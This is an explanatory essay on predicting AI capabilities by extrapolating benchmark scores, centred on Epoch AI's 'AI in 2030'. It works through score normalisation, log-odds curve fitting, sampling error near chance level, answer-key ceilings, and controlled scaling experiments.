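# Predicting AI capabilities from benchmark progress

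## The argument and the terms it uses

To predict AI capabilities from benchmark progress, a forecaster records how AI systems have scored on a fixed set of tasks, extends the trend, and infers what later systems will be able to do. *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI development, makes a detailed case for this method. Google DeepMind, whose future models are among those the report forecasts, commissioned it, and Epoch AI states that the conclusions are the authors' own. The report's central claim is that once performance on a task begins to improve as models scale up, it tends to keep improving predictably. If that is right, today's benchmark results can help predict what AI will be able to do in 2030.

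### Benchmarks, compute and loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2024, contains 448 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Blind guessing would score about 25%, which is the benchmark's chance level. A score at chance level gives very little information about a model, because a model that is almost able to answer the questions can get the same score as one that is nowhere near.

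Human scores provide a reference point for model scores. According to the description in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, with unrestricted web access and over half an hour per question on average. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, when the benchmark came out.

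A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates one model from another. GPQA lasted longer than most, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) counts it as clearly saturated. Deveci and Ataman's *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) says benchmarks saturate because models really do get better and because many benchmark datasets have probably ended up in the training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds that a benchmark far too hard for a group of models also hides the differences between them. So any single benchmark gives a forecaster useful readings only over a limited range of scores between chance and the ceiling.

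Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Scaling means training or running models with more compute, usually with more data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as well. Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses to produce answers.

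During pretraining, the first long stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Its average error is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Loss falls with compute roughly along a power law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces this finding to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. In its simplest form, the law is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Each tenfold increase in C then multiplies L by 10^(−b).

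That regularity is the best-established finding in the field, but few people care about loss for its own sake. A lower loss means that the model predicts text better. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model will answer a GPQA question correctly, and forecasting from benchmarks depends on how loss relates to benchmark accuracy.

### The premises

Written out as an argument, *AI in 2030* runs as follows:

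1. The compute that goes into the largest models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, which gives the largest models of 2030 about 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025.
2. Once a task has begun to show progress with scaling, performance on it tends to keep improving with further scaling.
3. Existing benchmarks, for all their faults, cover many abilities that would be useful in the world.
4. Extrapolated benchmark scores therefore give a minimum forecast of what AI will be able to do.

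Epoch AI measures 4.4-fold annual growth in compute since 2010, most of it from higher spending and the rest from better hardware. Fourfold annual growth over five years multiplies compute by 1,024, which explains figures like 1,000. Epoch AI also projects training runs of 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and compares the jump to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. These round numbers agree only roughly, since 10^29 FLOP is 200 times the compute of the Grok 4 run. The report examines possible limits on the trend, including money, data, electrical power and chip production, and finds no single one that would clearly stop it before 2030. It treats investors' willingness to keep paying as the largest uncertainty.

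On the report's own figures, though, the growth in training compute can perhaps last until 2030, but not much beyond. The report projects that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow only 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the largest training runs. Training runs can outpace capacity for now because a frontier run occupies only about 2.5% of it while it lasts. After five years, capacity would be about 64 times larger, and a run 1,000 times larger than today's but no longer in duration would need nearly 40% of it. If training compute grew fivefold a year, there would not be enough capacity.

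Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is less confident even about the years before that. Investors who are unsure of their returns will prefer to scale up tenfold, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next step. Each step takes longer than the last, because renting chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. The article's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Companies could put off the slowdown in training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the chips.

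*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI agents can complete. If compute growth slows as OpenAI itself projects, agents reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest. No such slowdown is visible yet in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which in November 2026 still gave fivefold annual growth in compute for frontier language models. But that figure is an average since 2020, so it would be slow to reflect a recent slowdown.

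The argument depends mostly on the premise that progress continues once it has begun, and Epoch AI gives several conditions for when it has begun. The executive summary requires "substantive progress" on a task. Elsewhere, "initial signs" of a capability are enough, or scores that have started to rise above random chance. In the appendix on method, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and recommends this approach particularly once scores have reached the middle of the range. GPT-4's 39% on GPQA Diamond would meet the looser conditions but arguably not the stricter ones. The choice of condition matters because a forecaster who waits for mid-range scores has much less progress left to predict.

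The report's main evidence on this point is a 2024 paper by David Owen, also of Epoch AI. The report claims only that further scaling improves performance predictably "in most cases", and that the relationship is tightest when a developer enlarges a model without changing its architecture, data mix or settings.

Talk of scaling "hitting a wall" combines several worries about this premise, which the report separates. The first is that the law for pretraining loss might break down, but the report finds little public evidence of this. The second is that the law might hold while scores on actual tasks disappoint. On this point, the report cites GPT-4.5, which scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. The usual gains from ten times the compute were 14% and 19%, so GPT-4.5 is on trend if it had roughly 25 times the compute of GPT-4o. The comparison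 therefore depends on how accurately that ratio is estimated. The report accepts the third worry, that further scaling is getting harder to pay for and to supply.

Benchmarks cover useful abilities better in some fields than in others. SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, consists of real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. Mathematics benchmarks tend to use exams and questions with checkable numerical answers, which are further from mathematicians' everyday work. The report therefore bases its picture of 2030 on benchmark scores, how people already use AI systems, and what specialists in each field expect.

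The word "minimum" is easy to take too strongly. The forecast is a minimum for the list of tasks, because AI should keep getting better at the things it is already getting better at, whatever else it learns to do. The projected score on any one benchmark is more like a central estimate, and the actual score could be higher or lower. AI could fall short of the "minimum" if compute growth slows, or if high scores turn out to mean less than they seem to.

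### What the report leaves open

The report gives no date for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. Benchmarks may leave out the human tasks that are hardest for AI, so nobody can say how close to general competence a system that solved every benchmark would be. Nobody can say when a system will solve them all either, because some benchmarks show no progress from which to extrapolate.

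The method works poorly for tasks on which models have made no progress. The report's example, as of September 2025, was proving a substantive new theorem without human help. When every model scores at chance, there is no upward trend to extend, so it is hard to tell how much more compute the first improvement will take. The report also lists weaknesses in the models of its time, such as unreliable reasoning, poor use of very long documents, and trouble taking consequential actions in the real world. It makes no claim about which of these more compute would fix.

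A capability forecast also does not cover when people will put the capability to use. At current approval times, the drugs that regulators approve by 2030 are already in development, whatever AI can do for drug discovery by then.

### Two ways the forecast could be too high

Epoch AI gives two main reasons why its method might be too aggressive. One is that benchmarks may not represent the abilities they are meant to measure, so a model could approach a perfect score and still be unable to do the corresponding work. Epoch AI replies that in several fields, including software engineering and biology, there is already some evidence that benchmark progress accompanies real-world progress. This is a limited answer, because two things can rise together while one stays far below the other. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test in which none of six models met its standard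 for an employee, including the two at the top of the institute's own capability index.

The other reason is overfitting, where developers tune a model to a benchmark so closely that its score rises more than its ability. The report accepts that this spoils comparisons between models at a given moment, but argues that it does less damage to forecasts over several years. Developers overfitted to earlier benchmarks too, and solving those still coincided with real gains in related abilities. If scores overstate progress, the extrapolations will be too aggressive but still informative.

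Whether that reply works depends on how overfitting changes over time. If tuning adds the same few points to every generation of models, the trend line is too high but has the right slope, and the forecast predicts dates that are only slightly too early. If the pressure to score well grows from year to year, the slope is inflated too, and the error grows with every year of the forecast. The historical argument shows that past benchmarks kept some connection with ability, but it cannot show that the connection is still as strong.

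### Why compute comes before algorithms and data

One objection to forecasting from compute is that it leaves out much of what improves AI, namely better algorithms and better data. Epoch AI agrees that both matter but argues that compute is the input that limits the pace of progress.

On algorithms, the report follows the "Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run. The report's examples include the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and large-scale pretraining. Some evidence also suggests that researchers need growing amounts of compute to find new algorithms, and several leading researchers expect the missing ideas for advanced AI to arrive before the hardware. If all of this holds, algorithmic progress accompanies compute growth and does not need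 a separate forecast.

The report argues that developers of general-purpose models can still draw on public text, images, audio and video for at least a few years. After that, they can partly replace human writing by using compute to have models generate training material on problems where a program can check the answer. The reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly started from tens of millions of human-written tokens (word fragments) and produced trillions. But the report acknowledges that models may be unable to generate examples of abilities they lack altogether, and that in fields such as molecular biology the missing data come from laboratory experiments.

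The report calls the role of algorithms "a key uncertainty", and the evidence on their contribution fits poorly with the view that compute matters most. Epoch AI's article *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold every year, while training compute grows about fivefold. Taken at face value, these figures imply that better methods contribute at least as much as bigger training runs.

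Reasoning models illustrate the difficulty. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises an April 2026 analysis that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared in September 2024, while models without such training improve by 6 points a year. The growth rate of training compute did not jump in the same way, so it cannot by itself explain the change.

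Epoch AI had considered this case and defended its view. It noted that many researchers had predicted that better use of inference compute would be necessary, that the technique began to work only once models were large enough, and that reasoning models themselves improve with more training compute. These points make the episode compatible with a compute-driven account, but they do not make its timing predictable, and Epoch AI concedes that breakthroughs in areas where AI struggles are "inherently hard to predict". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that an extrapolation made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed, which is a harmless error for a forecast meant as a minimum.

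The report's dated forecasts come from curves that plot benchmark scores against calendar time, not compute. They therefore assume that the combination of compute, algorithms and data behind past scores will keep improving at the same pace. The claim that compute is the limiting input gives a reason to expect this, but someone could reject that claim and still accept the forecasts if they expected the pace to continue for other reasons.

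That reason would be much weaker if AI systems took over AI research, because improvements in algorithms might then lead to further improvements without additional hardware. The usual objection is that research requires experiments, which need compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, examines this objection and concludes that it is unconvincing. Epoch AI's report assumes that algorithms and compute will keep advancing together, but says that rapid automation of AI research is hard to rule out and would make progress faster than it projects.

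## How a benchmark score is extrapolated

In the appendix to *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI uses past benchmark scores to forecast future ones. It picks benchmarks closely related to a field of research, such as SWE-bench for software engineering, and collects results from leaderboards and model announcements. It keeps only the models that were plausibly the best on that benchmark when they came out, and rescales their scores so that chance level is 0 and a perfect result is 1. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the rescaled scores and draws a band around it that should contain 90% of new results. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and working through it shows which scores can support a forecast.

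### The formulas

Keeping only the best models makes the curve describe the frontier, since the many small, cheap models that developers also release would pull it down. It isn't always clear which models to keep, because some developers publish a score long before they release the model, or give few details of how they prompted and graded it. Keeping only the best also favours models that scored well by luck. If ten equally able models take a 200-question test with independent errors, the highest score will be on average about 5 points above their true level. This matters little while the number of competing models stays about the same, because it raises every point on the curve by a similar amount.

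The rescaling formula is

p = (s − c)/(1 − c)

where s is the raw score, c is the chance level and p is the normalised score. On a four-choice test c is 0.25, so a raw score of 62.5% gives p = 0.5. GPT-4's 39% on GPQA Diamond becomes 0.19. If a model knows some answers outright and guesses blindly at the rest, p is exactly the share of questions to which it knows the answer. Real models can often rule out one or two options, so this reading is only approximate.

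An S-curve becomes a straight line when p is converted into log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·x

Here x is either the date or the logarithm of training compute. The slope b is the speed of progress, and a sets the curve's position. Log-odds are 0 at p = 0.5, negative below it and positive above it. They have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line in log-odds can continue forever without predicting a score above 100%.

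### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains two models with the same architecture, data mix and settings, but gives the second ten times the compute. On a four-choice test, the first scores 40% and the second 55%. After rescaling the scores so that chance (25%) becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1, the log-odds rise from −1.39 to −0.41, a slope of 0.98 for each tenfold increase in compute. Adding 0.98 for each further tenfold increase and converting back to test scores gives forecasts of about 73% and then 87%.

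| Training compute | Raw score | Normalised score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| 10× | 55% | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| 100× | 73% (forecast) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 1,000× | 87% (forecast) | 0.83 | 1.56 |

The choice of curve hardly matters when scores are in the middle of the range. A straight line that adds 15 points at each step gives 70% and then 85%, close to the S-curve's forecasts. The two methods diverge only at the next step, where the straight line reaches 100% and the S-curve 95%.

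The number of questions in the test matters more. If there are 200, that alone gives the 73% forecast a 90% range of roughly 58% to 85%, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent. For the 87% forecast, the range is 66% to 96%. More models or more questions would narrow these ranges.

Epoch AI calculates its 90% band from the scatter of past scores around the curve and the uncertainty in the fitted a and b. It says the total uncertainty is higher. In calculating the band, it assumes that progress follows an S-curve, that the chosen ceiling is correct, and that the pace won't change.

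These assumptions have led to bad forecasts in other fields. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that S-curves often fit past data very well but still forecast badly. Data from before the midpoint contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about when growth will slow or where it will stop. In the paper's simulated epidemic, the fitted midpoint stayed close to the date of each new forecast until the real midpoint arrived, so the curve kept predicting that the slowdown was about to begin.

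A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so the ceiling can be fixed, which leaves only a and b to estimate. If the ceiling is estimated too, the results can be odd. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves with a free ceiling to the best scores over time on five benchmarks, with only 7 to 10 points for each. The estimated ceilings were 94% for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 92% for GPQA Diamond, and an impossible 104% for HumanEval, a programming benchmark. On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, a straight line fitted better than both kinds of S-curve tested, after a penalty for extra parameters. On MMLU, all three fitted almost equally well, so the data could hardly distinguish between them.

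However, a fixed ceiling doesn't guarantee the right curve below it. Sandberg and colleagues construct curves that are identical up to their midpoints and then approach the same ceiling at very different speeds. A benchmark could behave the same way if its last 20% of questions required a skill that the other 80% did not. Early scores wouldn't measure that skill, and the calculated band would still be misleadingly narrow.

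### Why a score near chance tells little

The worked example began at 40%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose instead that the only score available is 26% on a 200-question test. The standard error, which measures the typical error from having a limited number of questions, is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is about 3 points. A model that guessed blindly would score 26% or more about two times in five.

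Suppose too that the forecaster knows the slope, 0.98. A raw score of 26% normalises to 0.013, which has log-odds of −4.30. A raw score of 29% normalises to 0.053, which has log-odds of −2.88. At that slope, the gap of 1.43 corresponds to a nearly thirtyfold difference in compute. If compute grows fourfold to fivefold a year, as in Epoch AI's report, a three-percentage-point change in one score moves the forecast by two years or more.

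A raw score of 23% gives a negative normalised score, which has no log-odds, so the calculation fails. A forecaster can avoid this by fitting the S-curve directly to the scores, which allows values below zero. But the forecaster still can't tell from such a score which curve is right, because many different curves are almost flat near the bottom of the graph and fit the score about equally well.

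The next table repeats this calculation for higher scores on the 200-question test. The last two columns give the factor by which the compute needed to reach any later score would change if the model's true score were one standard error higher or lower.

| Raw score | Normalised score | Standard error | If one error higher | If one error lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.01 | 3.1 points | about 30 times less | undefined |
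| 31% | 0.08 | 3.3 points | 3 times less | 7 times more |
| 40% | 0.20 | 3.5 points | 1.9 times less | 2.1 times more |
| 55% | 0.40 | 3.5 points | 1.6 times less | 1.6 times more |
| 73% | 0.64 | 3.1 points | 1.5 times less | 1.5 times more |

The standard error barely changes from row to row, but its effect on the forecast shrinks from a factor of 30 to a factor of 1.5. Near chance, an S-curve is so flat that a few lucky guesses can raise the score as much as a large increase in compute does.

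Most of the uncertainty in the forecast comes from guessing. On a test with open answers, where the chance level is close to zero, a score of 1.3% has the same normalised value as 26% on the four-choice test. Its standard error is only 0.8 points, and raising the score by that much changes the forecast by a factor of 3, compared with 30 on the four-choice test. A model can rarely guess the answer to an open question, so even two or three correct answers are evidence of ability, whereas two or three extra correct answers on a multiple-choice test could easily be luck.

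Even these calculations are probably too generous, because they treat the questions as independent, and many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), standard errors that account for such groups can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. With errors that large, even a score of 34% on the 200-question test would be within one standard error of chance. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using simple error bars like these on any test with fewer than a few hundred questions, and a 200-question test is near that limit.

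Researchers often deal with the problem by discarding the weakest models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* omits the smallest Qwen 2.5 model from its GPQA data because even the next size up scores close to chance. In some controlled experiments, researchers drop every run that scores within 5 points of chance.

### When progress counts as substantive

Epoch AI uses three conditions more or less interchangeably for when progress has begun: "substantive progress", scores above random chance, and mid-range scores. Under this arithmetic, they lead to very different forecasts.

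Rising above chance is the weakest of the three. On a 200-question, four-choice test, a model must score about 31% to rule out blind guessing at the 5% significance level. The forecaster can then be fairly confident that progress has begun, but the model's position on the curve is still uncertain by a factor of 3 in one direction and 7 in the other, and the speed of progress is even less clear. Suppose one model scores 31% and another, with ten times the compute, scores 40%. The estimated slope is 1.06 with a standard error of 0.66, so its 90% range just includes zero. For the worked example's scores of 40% and 55%, the slope is 0.98 with a standard error of 0.35.

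Position can be estimated much more precisely from mid-range scores. Between normalised scores of about 0.2 and 0.8 (raw scores of 40% to 85% on a four-choice test), it is uncertain by a factor of about two or less. If the ceiling is also unknown, Sandberg and colleagues give a reason to wait longer before extrapolating, until scores have passed the midpoint, which is 62.5% on a four-choice test with a perfect answer key.

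"Substantive progress" has no numerical definition. Based on the arithmetic, it could be defined as at least two successive frontier scores far enough above chance that their error corresponds to no more than about a factor of two in compute. This requires a score of about 40% on a 200-question test, but 29% would be enough on a 2,000-question test, and the required score would be lower still with open answers. No single score can serve as the threshold for every benchmark, because the definition depends on how far a score is from chance relative to its error.

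In practice, Epoch AI seems to apply something like this stricter condition. PutnamBench asks for formal proofs of problems from a university mathematics competition, and models had made some early progress on it when the report came out. Epoch AI judged this "not enough to be confident in a timeline". Elsewhere, the report says more loosely that "initial signs" of a capability are enough. This is reasonable for predicting further progress, which is likely once scores on a task are clearly above chance, but predicting when it will happen requires better data.

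By this standard, GPT-4's 39% on GPQA Diamond was just about usable. It was more than four standard errors above chance, and its normalised value of 0.19 was close to the lower end of the useful range. But to estimate the slope, a forecaster in 2023 would also have needed a second score of similar quality, and a score of 28% or 30% from an earlier model would not have qualified.

### Compute or calendar time

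The worked example put compute on the horizontal axis, whereas Epoch AI puts the date there.

The two approaches can agree, and a short derivation shows when. Let C be training compute and let A measure the quality of algorithms, so that doubling A improves a model as much as doubling its compute would. The S-curve is then

logit(p) = a + b·log₁₀(A·C)

and the log-odds rise each year by

b × (yearly growth of C + yearly growth of A)

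with both growth rates counted in factors of ten. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives an equation of the same form for the length of task that AI agents can complete. If b and both growth rates stay constant, log-odds rise in a straight line over time, and a curve fitted to dates gives the same forecast as one fitted to compute.

Fourfold annual growth in compute is 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which adds another 0.54. The total is 1.15 orders of magnitude a year, so a step in the worked example that requires ten times the compute takes between ten and eleven months. Without algorithmic progress, it would take 20 months.

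If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year but algorithms keep improving at the old rate, each step takes 14 months. But in the simplest model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the overall rate of progress, and each step takes 21 months. The effect is smaller if researchers' labour also contributes to new algorithms and growth in that labour doesn't slow too. A curve fitted to dates can't distinguish between these cases, because past data cover only a period when compute, labour and algorithms all grew together.

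A curve fitted to compute has a related problem if the models come from different years. Later models use more compute and better algorithms, so the fitted slope includes the gains from both. With the growth rates above, a true slope of 0.98 would be estimated as 1.87. Forecasts from the steeper slope will be right as long as algorithms keep improving in step with compute, but they will be far too optimistic for a developer who uses old algorithms with ten times the compute.

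The slope b also has to stay the same as methods change. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tests this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using task length as the measure of ability. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, with some levelling off among the largest models. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from only two families. The formula also leaves out other changes, such as giving models better tools or letting them use more compute per question, as reasoning models do.

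*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly and found them similarly accurate. It fitted the same two-parameter S-curve to frontier scores, once against release date and once against the logarithm of compute. The study used six benchmarks and 38 models, fitting the curves to older models and checking the forecasts against newer ones. The typical error was 12.5 points with dates and 11.9 points with compute, but the data included too few frontier models for that difference to mean much.

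The near-tie is expected, because compute grew and algorithms improved steadily over the period. It doesn't show that the two would still agree after a slowdown. Pimpale and colleagues see no inherent reason for a release date to affect a model's performance, and they treat it as a stand-in for growth in compute and improvement in algorithms. They use it in their forecasts because developers no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models. Epoch AI's use of dates has the same practical advantage, but its 90% bands therefore don't include the risk that compute growth slows, which the report discusses separately.

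### Ceilings below 100%

The normalisation formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If some answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will lose marks for correct answers, so the real ceiling will be below 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mentions this as a reason scores might level off early.

The correction replaces 1 with the real ceiling u, so that p = (s − c)/(u − c). If 10% of the answer key in the worked example is wrong, u is 0.90. The same two scores, 40% and 55%, then give a slightly steeper slope of 1.05 but lower forecasts.

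| Training compute | Forecast with a ceiling of 100% | Forecast with a ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 73% | 71% |
| 1,000× | 87% | 82% |
| 10,000× | 95% | 87% |

Epoch AI acknowledges that errors in the answer key can make a perfect score impossible, but expects little effect on its fits because most of its data lie well below the ceiling. This is correct for the next step, where the two forecasts differ by only 2 points. The ceiling matters more for predicting when a benchmark will be solved. If "solved" means 95%, the first curve reaches it two factors of ten after the 73% forecast, while the second never reaches it.

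RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, has the same difficulty, here because nobody knows the highest possible score. Epoch AI sets it at 1.5, the low end of the available estimates, while Pimpale and colleagues use 1.67. The choice hardly matters for a model that scores 0.5, because the normalised result is 0.33 or 0.30. It matters more for a model that scores 1.4, which would be at 0.93 or 0.84.

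A hidden ceiling can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose that ability improves at a constant rate and scores follow the 90% curve exactly, but the forecaster assumes a ceiling of 100%. The apparent slope falls from 0.98 for the first tenfold increase in compute to 0.88, 0.67 and 0.41 for the next three. Someone who fitted a curve to the later scores would conclude that scaling was becoming less effective.

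Epoch AI now corrects the scores in its capability index for benchmark errors wherever it knows the error rate. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers contained errors. The highest achievable score is therefore 57%, so a raw score of 40% is corrected to 40/57, or about 70%.

The error rate often isn't known so precisely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* considers whether faulty questions could explain why scores on one benchmark had stopped at about 80%. Separate analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%, which implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%. The share of problems that at least one model had ever solved was 87%. Because both figures are well above 80%, the report argues that faulty questions probably weren't holding scores down. The share of problems solved by at least one model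 is easy to obtain for any benchmark that many models have taken. It usually gives a lower limit for the ceiling, because some of the unsolved problems may just be hard.

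## Controlled experiments: the same recipe trained at larger scale

Controlled experiments isolate the effect of scale better than comparisons of published models, which differ in many ways besides compute. Researchers choose one recipe (an architecture, a mix of training data and a set of training settings), use it to train a series of small models, and fit a curve to the results. They then predict the score of a larger model, train that model, and compare. According to Epoch AI, progress is most predictable when only the scale changes, so this should be the easiest test for its premise to pass. If predictions failed in these experiments, forecasts for models with new recipes would have little support.

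### Two routes from compute to accuracy

A forecaster can go through pretraining loss or skip it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, go through it in two steps. The first formula predicts loss from compute:

L = E + λ·C^(−η)

This is the usual power law with an added floor, E, which is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The constants λ and η are estimated from small runs. The full version also accounts for the amount of text per parameter, because developers often train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, to get a good model that is cheap to run.

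The second formula predicts the error rate, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong:

Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

A model with a very high loss has an error rate close to ε. As the loss falls, the error rate drops below ε, and each equal reduction in loss multiplies that drop by the same factor. Putting the predicted loss into this formula gives the predicted error rate.

The direct route needs only one formula. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use

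−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the normalised score and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^(−α), so Q approaches 1 without ever passing it.

Developers have used both routes to predict the scores of their own models. OpenAI used the direct route for GPT-4, according to Krajewski and colleagues. It fitted a power law to smaller models and predicted GPT-4's result on HumanEval from runs with a thousandth of the compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is close to the left-hand side of the direct formula. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse as models grew, even when the overall trend was smooth. Meta used the two-step route for Llama 3. It predicted the probability the model would give to the correct choice on multiple-choice questions, then used an S-curve to convert that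 into accuracy. Developers can choose which of their predictions to publish, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such predictions fail.

The direct formula also produces an S-curve on a logarithmic compute axis, but a different one from the curve Epoch AI fits. Both curves can pass exactly through the two scores in the earlier worked example (40%, then 55% with ten times the compute), but they diverge at higher compute.

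| Training compute | Forecast from log-odds | Forecast from the direct formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 73% | 70% |
| 1,000× | 87% | 81% |
| 10,000× | 95% | 88% |

Two mid-range scores can't show which curve is right, and the curves' predictions for the next step differ by less than the sampling error of a 200-question test. But the direct formula predicts that reaching 95% will take about 30 times as much compute as the log-odds curve predicts, which is more than two years' growth if compute increases four- to fivefold a year.

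### Averages and single tasks

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the text datasets C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They fitted the loss formula to five small configurations and the error formula to those five plus a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Then they predicted the average error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks. That model used about 20 times as much compute as all the runs used to make the forecast combined.

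On RedPajama, the prediction had a relative error of 0.05%, or 0.02 percentage points for a model that gets 40% of questions wrong. That precision is partly luck, since the same method had a relative error of 2.94% on RefinedWeb and 3.6% for a smaller RedPajama model with much more training text. These errors are also small, about one percentage point for a model that gets 40% wrong.

Single tasks were much harder to predict. Gadre and colleagues report four of them separately:

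| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

These are all relative errors in the predicted error rate. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages. If the true error rate on it were 40%, an 80% relative error would put the forecast off by 32 percentage points, which is too far to be useful.

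Averages are easier to predict partly because misses in different directions cancel. If 17 forecasts each miss by about 10 points and the misses are independent, their average misses by about 2.4 points (10/√17). Averaging helps less if the misses are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the average would still be off by about 5 points. Gadre and colleagues' 17 tasks are not all independent, because two are versions of HellaSwag.

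Averaging also smooths out sudden changes. Suppose ten tasks each jump from 0% to 100%, but at ten different levels of compute. No single task has a gradual trend to extend, yet their average climbs steadily, 10 points at a time. A forecaster could correctly predict an average of 60% without knowing which six tasks the model will have solved.

A single benchmark's score is also an average, and averaging over questions smooths out changes on individual ones. That would explain how OpenAI could see a smooth trend on HumanEval while performance on some of its problems got worse as models scaled up. Averaging helps Epoch AI's method because most of the benchmarks it uses contain hundreds of questions, but it helps less if the questions all depend on the same skill and become solvable at about the same time. Gadre and colleagues' best result is therefore better evidence for forecasts of a broad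 index than for forecasts of GPQA or SWE-bench alone.

The two-step forecast was weaker at its second step, predicting accuracy. Gadre and colleagues predicted the large model's loss to within 0.7% using only the five smallest configurations, an extrapolation of more than 200-fold in compute. Their relative error in predicting average accuracy on RedPajama was 0.05% when they included the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but 10.64% when they used only those five. Very small models are less useful for predicting accuracy than loss, possibly because many of their scores are close to chance.

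The 17 tasks were chosen to avoid this problem. On each one, at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 or more points above chance. This requirement is close to Epoch AI's condition that progress must have begun. HellaSwag met it, so such a condition doesn't guarantee a usable forecast for a single task. But only one model of that size had to score that high, possibly after training on far more text than the models in the fit, so many of the scores behind the HellaSwag forecast may still have been near chance.

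### Predicting single benchmarks from larger runs

Krajewski and colleagues tested the premise under more favorable conditions, by forecasting from larger models. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. To test the direct formula, they fitted it to runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The largest run in the fit used about 25 times as much compute as the largest model behind Gadre and colleagues' forecasts.

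They left out any run that scored within 5 points of chance, because such scores varied too much and disturbed the fit. For multiple-choice tasks, they trained ten tiny models and used their average score as the chance level, rather than assuming it was exactly one in four or one in two.

Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The smallest error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and the largest was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The error on HellaSwag, where Gadre and colleagues' prediction had been far off, was 3.0 points. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since the recipes differ and the later study extrapolates less far, but the contrast suggests that single benchmarks can be predictable when the small models score well above chance.

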